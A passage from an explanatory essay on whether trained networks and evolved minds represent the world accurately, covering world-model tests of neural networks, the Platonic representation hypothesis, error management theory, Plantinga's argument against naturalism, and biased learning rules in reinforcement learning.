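The consistency test is strict, since a single disagreement about what can follow counts as a failure. An onward route counts as possible only if the network gives each turn a probability of at least 1 per cent. A network trained on shortest routes could therefore fail by giving a real street almost no probability because no efficient trip uses it. The detours are better evidence, because they test whether the network can still reach the destination from somewhere unexpected.

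The kind of training data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The network trained on traffic routes had 14 times as much data as the one trained on shortest routes and was much larger, but did no better. Both had seen only efficient trips, in which a driver never has to recover from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed their consistency tests and broke down as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games did well on both. Varied training has a similar effect on shortcuts.

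Researchers gave eight language models puzzles about who sits where among three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a full set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it was consistent about what could follow in only 21 per cent of cases. The most consistent model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, reached 53 per cent.

### Orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

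The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned the laws behind the orbits. They gave it brief further training on a new task and looked at how it generalised from a few examples. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. After seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, however, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and didn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that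 worked from the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

A smaller test covered three leading language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The prompt didn't mention forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had read a great deal of physics but didn't apply it. The test is weak evidence about today's frontier models, because it covered only five solar systems and the companies have since released much stronger models.

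Vafa and colleagues' method can also understate what a network has learned. They retrained an Othello network to report which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an otherwise identical network that had never learned Othello, so it had learned a lot about the board by predicting moves. Yet the two scored about the same on their general measure of whether a network treats identical boards alike. Networks that had learned Othello tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. Distinguishing such boards does little to help a network predict one move at a time, especially if it can look back at the full list of moves each time.

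The orbits may have a similar explanation, because a network can predict them without representing forces, just as Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network failed to represent forces partly because of how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't have calculated distances accurately.

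Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks more robust. They varied how many past positions a network could see, and used linear probes to find out what it represented. The figures are the share of variation that the probes could explain:

| Positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | About 90% |
| 2 | About 90% | 99.9% |

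The networks given a longer stretch of the past predicted orbits more accurately. Training for prediction therefore favoured Kepler's picture over Newton's when both were available. Kepler's picture isn't false, but it leaves out the cause of the motion, and its predictions would be wrong if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which show what information the networks contained but not whether the networks used it.

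### Do capable networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained in very different ways are coming to represent the world alike, which might be because they are all approaching the truth. One of their reasons is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, which is close to the argument from multiple tasks in evolution.

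The comparison uses nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. An image's neighbours are the ten other images that a vision network represents most similarly. Its caption's neighbours are the ten other captions that a language network represents most similarly. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match, meaning that the image and caption belong to the same pair. Complete agreement scores 1, and unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

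Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks represented images more similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision networks. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, meaning that on average the two networks shared fewer than two in ten of an item's nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. They also prove that certain idealised learners end up with the same representation whether they learn from images or text, but the proof assumes that each kind of data captures everything about the underlying events, and a caption clearly leaves out some of what a photograph shows.

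Later tests have weakened parts of the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures rise with the number of activations even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their own captions, and measured how high the scores still rose. After the correction, networks still agreed about which items were neighbours, but the trend towards a similar overall arrangement largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove such a trend, so it remains unclear whether the trend is real.

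In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among far more images and captions. The agreement score between a vision network and a language network fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two vision networks, or two language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. When there are few images to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Neither match is wrong, so this kind of disagreement doesn't show that either network represents the world inaccurately.

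The evidence on newer language models is mixed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models and found that recent ones, though better at reasoning and general knowledge, agreed with vision networks less than expected from the earlier trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that language and vision networks still agree with each other far less than networks of the same kind do. Factors other than general ability can also increase agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text network with 109 million parameters, trained by a different method, matched vision networks better than language models 660 times its size.

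*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. They need not be converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests the more modest reading that they converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. Networks could agree with each other and still be wrong, just as two frogs from the same pond would agree completely about which objects are alike while both confusing flies with BB pellets.

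Koepke and colleagues expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree broadly about categories. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, networks trained on them may agree about the myth too. Huh and colleagues note that researchers also tend to favour similar designs and aim for human-like performance, which may add to the agreement.

Shared data can't easily explain all the agreement. In a 2015 experiment that Huh and colleagues cite, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi connected part of a network trained on one collection of photographs to part of a network trained on another, and the combination worked well. But people took both sets of photographs, mostly of things they found worth photographing. A better test would compare networks whose data had no human selection in common, such as one trained on a robot's sense of touch and one trained on images from an unattended camera.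 Huh and colleagues say robotics has not yet shown the same level of convergence as vision and language.

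## When one kind of mistake costs more than another

Most of the false or incomplete pictures described so far persist because correcting them would benefit the agent little or not at all. The stronger claim of error management theory is that selection can favour errors in a particular direction. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed the theory in 2000, when many of their colleagues had concluded that human judgement was badly designed. In *Biases in Social Judgment* (2003), they argue that some biases aren't flaws, because when one kind of mistake does much more harm than its opposite, people do better to make the less harmful one often. The physician Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, since a detector that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is better than one that sometimes stays silent in a fire.

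### The threshold for acting

Suppose a walker sees something long and dark on the path, which may be a snake or a stick. Stepping back from a stick costs her 1 unit of effort, and treading on a snake costs her 99. (Each cost is the difference between the mistake and the right act in the same situation.) If p is the probability of a snake, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, walking on costs p × M on average and stepping back costs (1 − p) × F. She should therefore step back when

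p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a needless step back has a penalty of 1 and walking on when there is a snake has a penalty of 99, the threshold is a 0.01 probability of a snake. If she meets 100 such objects and two are snakes, stepping back from all of them makes her wrong 98 times, for a total penalty of 98. Walking on every time makes her wrong only twice, but the total penalty is 198.

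The threshold falls fastest when a miss is only somewhat more harmful than a false alarm. It is 0.5 when the two are equally harmful, 0.25 when a miss is three times as harmful, and 0.1 when it is nine times as harmful. McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that even a modest difference in harm can therefore change behaviour a great deal.

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, state the same rule in terms of evidence. If there are nine sticks for every snake, the walker should step back whenever

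P(what she sees | snake) / P(what she sees | stick) > 9 × F / M

which is 1/11 here. She should step back even if a stick is nearly 11 times as likely as a snake to look like that.

The rule can also favour disbelief. In another of Haselton and Nettle's examples, a woman is judging whether a man would stay to help raise a child. They assume that 60 per cent of men would. She loses 5 if she turns down a man who would have stayed, and 30 if she is deserted. She should accept him only if the probability that he will stay is above 30/35, or about 0.86. To get there from 60 per cent, she needs to see behaviour that is more than four times as likely from a man who would stay as from one who would leave.

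They use this reasoning to explain many findings, including people's readiness to fear snakes and the tendency to hear approaching sounds as closer than they are. They also apply it to the taste aversions that Garcia found in rats. Vampire bats don't form such aversions. They drink only fresh blood from live animals, so they have little use for a defence against spoiled or poisonous food.

### Caution without a false belief

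The walker who steps back when the probability of a snake is 0.02 correctly believes that the object is almost certainly a stick. A second walker could behave in exactly the same way because of a false belief. Suppose she steps back only when she thinks a snake is more likely than not, but she overestimates the odds of a snake by a factor of 99. When the true probability is 0.02, she puts it at 0.67. Her estimate passes 0.5 exactly when the true probability passes 0.01, so the two walkers step back on the same occasions, with the same results. As with Garcia's rats, nobody could tell from their behaviour which of them had the false belief.

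This is the central objection to error management theory as an account of belief. McKay and Efferson complain that its supporters often take biased behaviour as evidence of biased beliefs. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, both walkers believe there is a snake whenever they step back, whatever they really think.

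Haselton and Nettle's definition of bias is also odd. They call a judgement unbiased if it favours whichever possibility makes the evidence more likely. But if sticks are nine times as common as snakes and both mistakes are equally harmful, a sensible walker should conclude that she sees a snake only if the evidence is at least nine times as likely given a snake as given a stick. Haselton and Nettle would count her as biased against seeing snakes, although she is only allowing for how rare snakes are.

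Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, give an example that involves no false belief. Charles offers Ryan a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing a dollar. Ryan knows the odds and accepts. He will almost certainly lose his dollar, but on average he gains about $99 from the bet.

*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, by Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, similarly distinguishes cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which cannot. The second walker appears to have a cognitive bias but no outcome bias, since her estimates are wrong but her actions are as good as anyone's.

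If the walker already has the right threshold, overestimating the danger makes her worse off. A third walker who steps back at a probability of 0.01 and also overestimates the odds by a factor of 99 steps back whenever the true probability is above about 0.0001. If one object in 1,000 is a snake, she loses 999 units to false alarms to avoid one bite that would have done 99 units of harm. McKay and Efferson make the same point about approaching sounds. Someone who expects a falling rock too early is safer than someone who expects it too late, but someone who judges its arrival correctly and gets out of the way early does better still. Okasha's result about Bayesian updating implies that no false belief can do better than correct probabilities combined with the right thresholds.

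### Why the right threshold may not be available

Error management theory therefore explains false beliefs only if something prevents selection from producing accurate beliefs and suitable thresholds together. McKay and Efferson suggest that the brain circuits needed for accurate probabilities might use too much energy. They also consider whether people use the same general-purpose reasoning for many subjects, so that improving it for one makes it worse for another. But the second explanation fits badly with evolutionary psychology, the field the theory comes from. Evolutionary psychologists usually hold that the mind consists of many specialised parts, in which case selection could adjust each one separately.

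A limit on accuracy is also not enough by itself to make selection favour overestimating danger. Even if the walker's estimates are unavoidably rough, she can respond to them cautiously. Selection would favour overestimation only if her thresholds for acting were harder to change than her beliefs. They might be, because setting a threshold for each decision requires keeping track of how much harm each mistake would do, and she may have no time for this with a snake at her feet. An oversensitive snake detector would make her jump without that calculation. Johnson et al. (2013) side with error management theory, describing decision-making biases as adaptive solutions to problems in our evolutionary past. Finding out whether thresholds are harder to change than beliefs would take evidence about brains and genes, as well as about how harmful each mistake is.

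### One belief and several decisions

Philosophers call this reasoning the "better safe than sorry" argument, a label that Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, takes from Christopher Stephens. In Nanay's version, one mouse runs from anything that approaches, including the shadow of a plane. A calmer mouse runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. The jumpy mouse is usually wrong, but it will outlive the calm one wherever there are many cats without whiskers. Stich made an earlier version of the argument, and Dennett replied that such circumstances are rare.

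Nanay adds that it isn't clear which mouse is more reliable. The calm mouse's alarms are more often right, whereas the jumpy mouse is more likely to raise the alarm when there is a cat. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who distinguished these two kinds of reliability, noted that improving one tends to reduce the other. Which matters more depends on the surroundings. The jumpy mouse may starve where food is scarce and running away uses a lot of energy.

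Stephens analysed the argument in *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* (2001). According to a commenter on Leiter's *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, Stephens's conclusion depends on how widely an animal uses the belief. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined an animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and so flees sooner. This distortion helps the animal if it affects only how it sees possible predators. If the animal sees everything as closer than it is, it will also underestimate how far it has to go for food, and the losses may cancel the gain in safety.

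The snake example shows how this happens. Suppose a hunter who eats snakes sees the object on the path. He has to decide whether to step back, with the same costs as before, and whether to throw his spear. Throwing it at a stick costs him 9, because he may break it, and failing to throw it at a real snake costs him 1, a lost meal. The thresholds are 0.01 for stepping back and 0.9 for throwing. If the true probability of a snake is 0.02, three kinds of hunter would do as follows:

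| Hunter | His estimate | Steps back | Throws spear | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with a threshold for each decision | 0.02 | Yes | No | 1.0 |
| Accurate, with a threshold of 0.5 for both | 0.02 | No | No | 2.0 |
| Overestimates the odds 99 times, with a threshold of 0.5 for both | 0.67 | Yes | Yes | 9.8 |

The false belief that protected the second walker now makes the hunter throw his spear at sticks. Even if he can't use separate thresholds, he would do better with an accurate belief. Overestimating the danger would help him only if the loss from a wasted throw were about 1 or less, because then the danger of a bite would outweigh everything else he used the belief for. This is another way that having many tasks favours accuracy.

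It also makes the theory harder to test. A false belief is most likely to survive if it guides only one decision, as a startle response does. But a state that only makes an animal jump away from snake-like things is hardly a belief about snakes in McKay and Dennett's sense, which requires a belief to combine with different goals. The state could equally well be a low threshold for jumping.

Even a jumpy animal needs some accurate beliefs. Nanay argues that selection favours correct representations of whatever directly guides an action. To pick up an apple, an animal has to get the apple's position, size and weight right. Similarly, the jumpy mouse can be wrong about whether the thing behind it is a cat, but it has to be right about where that thing is.

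### Testing for a false belief

The hunter example suggests one way to tell a false belief from caution. Someone who overestimates the chance of a snake should make mistakes in every decision that depends on that estimate, while someone who is merely cautious will make them only where caution is useful. Another test is to make a false alarm as harmful as a miss. A cautious person who learns of the change will adjust at once, but someone with a false belief will not. Researchers can also ask people for their estimates directly, or reward them equally for every correct answer.

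Some of the evidence for error management theory looks like caution rather than false belief when judged this way. In one experiment, people watched the experimenter fill two containers with sugar from the same box. They then preferred the sugar labelled "table sugar" to the sugar labelled "NOT sodium cyanide", though they could hardly have believed that the second container held poison. Haselton and Nettle also cite studies in which people kept their distance from AIDS patients while understanding that mere contact doesn't transmit the disease.

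The experiments on snakes and electric shocks are better evidence of a false belief. Participants saw pictures, some with a shock, and overestimated how often shocks accompanied snakes and spiders. They made no such mistake about flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. They were giving estimates, not avoiding anything, so a low threshold for action doesn't explain the result. Nor does ordinary experience, which should make people associate shocks with damaged outlets more than with snakes. But the effect was strongest in people with a phobia, and others showed it mainly when the frightening pictures appeared more often.

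Haselton and Buss's best-known prediction is that men overestimate women's sexual interest, because a missed opportunity would have harmed their male ancestors more than a rejection. In a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey, pairs of men and women who had never met talked briefly while hidden observers watched. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers did. Haselton and Buss later found that men gave higher ratings overall, but men and women agreed closely about which signals showed more interest, with correlations above 0.9. So the men were good at telling signals apart and differed from women mainly in reading more interest into all of them.

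McKay and Efferson take this as real evidence of biased belief, since the male and female observers had seen the same thing and could not all be right. They add that men and women might have started with different expectations, each justified by their experience, although they think Haselton and Buss offer convincing evidence against this. The disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong. Other studies compared men's estimates with the women's own reports, but these are a good standard only if women report their interest accurately.

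Equal rewards don't always reveal what people believe either. In 2009, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit and other resources on a computer and guess after each attempt whether the next would succeed. Every correct guess earned the same amount. People guessed as though successes came in clusters, which is often true of fruit in nature, but the sequence was as random as coin tosses. McKay and Efferson object that no way of guessing a random sequence earns more than any other, so even someone who knew it was random could have guessed like this. They propose telling people there will be exactly 50 successes and 50 failures. If the first two attempts succeed, only 48 of the remaining 98 will, so anyone who still guesses success is giving up money.

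Efferson and colleagues ran an experiment to test how present costs and an inherited bias affect choices. People chose between two options under various costs of error, and some received a prompt meant to activate a supposed bias towards seeing deliberate agents behind events. The costs changed people's choices in the expected direction, but the prompt had no detectable effect. The bias may not exist, or the prompt may have failed to activate it.

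Their mathematical model suggests that such a bias could be hard to detect, because evidence can correct beliefs unless the bias is strong. Suppose our walker thinks each glance at the object is right 70 per cent of the time. If the object is a stick and a bias makes her glances right only 60 per cent of the time, she will still usually conclude that it is a stick after enough glances. More glances would tend to mislead her only if the bias made most of them wrong.

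## False beliefs that make up for other faults

The walker who overestimated the odds of a snake by a factor of 99 did well only because her threshold for acting was also wrong, in a way that cancelled the first mistake. Alvin Plantinga built an argument against naturalism on this kind of cancellation. Economists and neuroscientists have since described cases where two faults offset each other regularly enough for selection to favour having both.

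### Paul and the tiger

Plantinga defines naturalism as the view that there is no God or anything like God. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he asks how likely it is that unguided evolution would produce reliable minds, ones whose beliefs are mostly true. The answer depends on how beliefs affect behaviour. He argues that reliable minds would be improbable if beliefs don't affect behaviour at all, if they affect it only through the physical properties of brain states, regardless of what the beliefs are about, or if their content affects behaviour but does more harm than good.

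That leaves the common-sense view, on which the content of beliefs guides behaviour and helps people survive. Plantinga thinks that even then the probability that beliefs are mostly true is lower than most people expect, because behaviour also depends on desires, and a false belief combined with the right desire can still save someone's life. He imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who sees a hungry tiger approaching. Paul might want a tiger to eat him, but run off to look for another because he thinks this one won't. He might want to pet the tiger and believe that the best way to do it is to run away. Or he might think the tiger is a recurring illusion, and have resolved to run a mile whenever he sees it to keep his weight down.

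Many such pairs of belief and desire could produce any given useful action, so Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, calls the usefulness of our behaviour "at best a third-rate reason" for thinking our beliefs mostly true. He concludes that if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. He argues that anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to doubt everything they believe, including naturalism.

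### Why the pairs come apart

Paul's false beliefs protect him only when paired with the desires that Plantinga gave him. If the Paul who wanted a tiger to eat him started wanting to live, he would stay where he was, since he believes this tiger is harmless. These pairs of beliefs and desires also fail in new situations. If Paul is safely up a tree when the tiger arrives, and he believes that running away is the way to pet it, he will climb down and run. If he is running a mile to lose weight, he will pass a cave he could have hidden in because he hasn't yet finished the mile.

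A true belief can serve many different goals. Someone who knows that tigers eat people can use this to escape from a tiger, keep a child away from it or lead an enemy towards it. Suppose Paul has ten goals and knows of ten kinds of object. Ten sets of true beliefs, one for each kind of object, will serve all ten goals and any new goal he acquires. If his beliefs are false in unrelated ways, they must separately happen to produce the right action for each of the 100 combinations of goal and object.

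Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object to how Plantinga reaches his low probability. Selection acts on the variants that actually occur in a population, not on every imaginable variant. Machine guns would help zebras against lions, but zebras don't have them because no ancestral zebra did. Plantinga would need evidence that some of our ancestors had Paul's strange beliefs and desires. Counting the conceivable pairs of beliefs and desires doesn't provide that evidence, just as counting conceivable payoff functions didn't show which ones animals face.

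Plantinga has a better example than the one about Paul. A tribe might believe that everything is a witch, and think "this witch is good to eat" or "that witch will eat me if I give it a chance". If there are no witches, these beliefs are false. They still work with any desire and in new situations, because the tribe ascribes the right properties to the right things. Plantinga replies to the objection that such beliefs are still loosely accurate by saying that one can invent stranger schemes. The tribe might think that what we call redness is itself a witch that some things have, in which case its beliefs couldn't possibly be true.

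The reply shows that a whole system of false beliefs could guide behaviour perfectly. For its beliefs to do this, though, the tribe must distinguish food from predators wherever we do and make the same predictions about both. Its belief in witches doesn't help it do either. The tribe's picture of the world is as good as ours in discrimination and structure, and worse only in the share of its beliefs that are true.

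It is also unclear whether the tribe's thoughts would be about witches. In a later version of the argument, Plantinga says that a brain state causes the same useful behaviour whether its content is true or false. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's evolutionary argument*, replies that there are conceptual constraints on what content a belief is likely to have. For example, if a state sends people to the river whenever they are thirsty, it would be perverse to interpret it as the belief that the river is dry. If Law is right, or if Millikan is right about what the frog's state means, useful behaviour and true content are harder to separate than Plantinga supposes.

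### Whether naturalists should doubt their own minds

Plantinga supports the last step of his argument with a story about a space explorer who finds something like a radio on a distant planet. It emits English sentences about things he knows nothing about, such as whether Caesar had eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. At first the explorer believes them. Then he realises he has no idea who made the device or why, so he can't estimate how likely it is to be right. Plantinga says the explorer should stop believing the device, and that naturalists should treat their own minds the same way.

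In an essay published by Internet Infidels, Paul Draper argues that this conclusion doesn't follow if the probability that our minds are reliable can't be estimated. He thinks it would follow if the probability were low, but denies that it is. Fitelson and Sober add that an improbable outcome need not count against a theory that has other support. Someone who draws the seven of diamonds has no reason to conclude that the deck was unusual, although the chance of drawing that card was 1 in 52.

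Plantinga replies to such appeals that a naturalist's other evidence comes from the same suspect mind. He quotes Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. This is a fair point against anyone who already doubts all their faculties, but a theist who doubted them all would be equally stuck. Plantinga thinks theism doesn't lead to this doubt, because a God who wanted people to have knowledge would probably have given them reliable minds. His claim that naturalism defeats itself therefore depends on the probability of reliable minds being low or unknown if naturalism and evolution are true, and the story of Paul gives little support for that.

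The exchange does settle that one kind of useful act, such as running from tigers, is poor evidence of true belief. Competence across many goals and situations is much better evidence, though not for the truth of beliefs that make no practical difference. Plantinga says that even if useful behaviour made true beliefs likely, the same wouldn't hold for philosophical or highly abstract scientific beliefs. Fitelson and Sober also expect evolved minds to be more reliable about survival than about philosophy, theology or theoretical science, so they recommend judging the reliability of beliefs subject by subject.

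### Distorted probabilities for distorted values

Paul's two oddities cancel by coincidence, but faults can also cancel systematically. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, the best outcome still available generally requires departing from the other conditions too. *Probability Weighting as Evolutionary Second-best* (Herold and Netzer, 2011) applies this idea to how people judge risks.

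Psychologists have found that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. People also become less sensitive to gains and losses as these grow, so a gain of 16 might feel only four times as good as a gain of 1. Earlier work suggested that this second distortion helps animals with limited perception, because it makes them most sensitive where close decisions are common. Herold and Netzer assume this distortion and ask which perception of probabilities would work best alongside it.

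Suppose a hunt gains x units of food if it succeeds and loses y if it fails. If q is the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the hunt is worthwhile on average when

q × x > y

Now suppose a hunter feels only the square root of each gain and loss. Taking square roots of both sides gives

√q × √x > √y

so the hunter will make exactly the right decisions if he also perceives the odds as their square root. A 1 in 10 chance has odds of 1/9. He should perceive these as 1/3, which is a 1 in 4 chance. Similarly, he should see a 90 per cent chance as 75 per cent. If each hunt has a 1 in 10 chance of success and failure loses 1 unit, hunters with different distortions would decide as follows:

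| Gain from success | True average result | Distorted values only | Both distortions | Distorted probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | Stays home | Stays home | Hunts |
| 16 | +0.7 | Stays home | Hunts | Hunts |
| 100 | +9.1 | Hunts | Hunts | Hunts |

The hunter with both distortions always makes the right choice. If only his values were distorted, he would miss a good hunt, so the false probabilities are useful to him. They become harmful once he values food correctly, because they then lead him to go on a bad hunt.

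Herold and Netzer prove that for hunts like these the correction is perfect only if felt value is a power of the true amount, as the square root is. For other value functions without extra aversion to losses, the best correction still raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, but some mistakes remain. With more than two possible results, no fixed distortion of probabilities can be perfect. In their calculations with two possible gains and two possible losses, the best distortion gave the square-root hunter 99.7 per cent of the fitness of an undistorted one. When values were undistorted, it was best to leave probabilities undistorted too.

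In the model, optimism can also correct for loss aversion. If losses feel one and a half times as bad as equal gains feel good, the best correction is to see a fifty-fifty chance of success as 60 per cent.

Selection could in principle correct both distortions, but Herold and Netzer cite Michael Waldman's 1994 point that sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations of traits. If a hunter with neither distortion has children with someone who has both, some children may inherit accurate values and distorted probabilities. Those children will go on bad hunts, so the improvement may never spread.

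The model directly predicts that people with more distorted values also have more distorted probabilities. Herold and Netzer knew of no study that tested this properly. They calculated correlations from two small experiments, with 10 and 16 people, and both were close to zero. A larger experiment with 448 people found that 20 per cent distorted neither values nor probabilities, while 80 per cent distorted probabilities in the expected way. But the values of that 80 per cent didn't have the shape the model assumes for losses.

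It is also unclear whether this is a case of false belief. A hunter might know that his chance is 1 in 10 and still give success more weight when he decides. The distortion is necessary only because in the model he must perceive a given probability the same way whatever the stakes. If his perception could vary with the stakes, it could always correct his values perfectly.

### Learning more from good news

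A bias in learning can make up for unsteady choices. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, simulated learners that repeatedly chose between two options. Each option paid either 1 or 0, with its own probability of paying 1. After each choice the learner saw what both options had paid, and updated its estimate V of each option's value by the rule

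new V = V + α × (R − V)

where R is the payout and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. An unbiased learner always uses the same rate. A learner with confirmation bias uses a higher rate for results that support its choice, which are better-than-expected payouts from the chosen option and worse-than-expected payouts from the other. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) reports experiments in which people learned in this way.

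The simulated choices were noisy. The learner picked option 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp((V₂ − V₁) / β))

where a larger β means more random choices. Suppose the options pay with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and β is 0.3. If an unbiased learner's estimates settle at the true values, it picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. If confirming results have three times the learning rate of disconfirming ones, and both rates are low, the estimates settle at about 0.81 and 0.19. The gap between the options now looks twice as large, so the same noise reverses fewer choices. The biased learner picks the better option 89 per cent of the time, and its average payout rises from 0.57 to about 0.62.

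Lefebvre and colleagues tested 45 pairs of probabilities and a wide range of learning rates. Over 1,024 choices with stable probabilities, they compared the best biased learner with one that simply averaged all the payouts it had seen:

| Noise (β) | Advantage of the biased learner |
|---|---|
| 0 | About −0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 5.5% |

When choices were noisy, a biased learner also beat the best unbiased one if the probabilities switched during the task or drifted gradually. The advantage disappeared when choices were so noisy that they were almost random.

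Without noise to correct for, the bias can do serious harm. In the example above, a learner that always takes the option it thinks is better can get stuck on the worse one if confirming results have more than about 1.9 times the learning rate of disconfirming ones. At three times the rate, it would come to value the worse option at about 0.62 and the better one at 0.38, nearly the reverse of the truth. This happens even though it sees every payout from both options, because it gives less weight to those that contradict its beliefs. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) describes a similar danger for people. Expecting something to hurt can make it hurt more, and if people also learn less from evidence against their expectations, they may never correct a false one.

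Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased learner with less noise could do as well as a biased one with more. If the noise can't change, a learner could keep accurate estimates and double the difference between them before choosing, and it would make nearly the same choices as the biased one. The two would behave differently if each play of the better option cost 0.7. The learner with accurate estimates would decline, since the option pays only 0.65 on average, but the biased learner would expect 0.81 and be inclined to play at a loss.

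The right bias also depends on what the learner can see. When it sees only the reward from the option it chose, learning more from good news helps if both options rarely give a reward, and learning more from bad news helps if both usually do. People don't seem to adjust this way. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review of such biases, finds that people and other animals generally learn more from good news across different tasks, which makes them expect too much reward. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the bias may have suited ancestors whose important decisions were quick and therefore noisy. People who can take their time may be better off without it.

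### Optimism that makes a learner explore

Programmers sometimes make learning algorithms optimistic about untried options to encourage exploration, whereas optimism about a choice already made discourages a learner from trying anything else.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5 and lever B always gives 0.8. A learner starts by estimating both at 0 and always pulls the lever with the higher estimate. If it happens to pull A first, its estimate of A rises above 0 and it never tries B. Now suppose it starts by overestimating both at 1, and each pull moves its estimate of that lever halfway towards the reward. If it pulls A first, its estimate of A falls to 0.75. B now has the higher estimate, so it pulls B, and that estimate falls to 0.9. From then on it keeps pulling B, and its estimate of B approaches the true value of 0.8.

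The learner corrects its false belief about B because acting on that belief produces evidence against it. The learner still overestimates A, but this doesn't affect its choices. If A later began to give a reward of 1, the learner would have no reason to try it again and find out, because this kind of optimism encourages exploration only at the start.

The alternative is to give the learner an explicit reason to explore. A common method is to choose the option with the highest

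V + c × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices so far, n is the number of times the learner has tried that option, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c is 0.5, and after 100 choices the learner has pulled A four times and B 96 times. Lever A scores 0.5 + 0.54, or 1.04, and B scores 0.8 + 0.11, or 0.91, so the learner tries A again. It does so while correctly estimating that A pays 0.5. The bonus for a neglected lever keeps growing slowly, so the learner never stops checking altogether. If it also gives more weight to recent payouts, it will eventually notice that A has improved.

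Optimism and the bonus both make up for the learner's fault of considering only its next payout. An agent that looked further ahead wouldn't need either. Suppose it knows that A pays 0.5 and correctly thinks B is equally likely to pay 0.8 every time or nothing every time. A single pull of B pays only 0.4 on average. But if the agent has ten pulls left, it can try B once and return to A if B pays nothing. Half the time it earns 8 and half the time 4.5, for an average of 6.25, compared with 5 from pulling A every time. This is Good's argument for gathering evidence, except that the agent may now give up some payout on its first pull to get the evidence.

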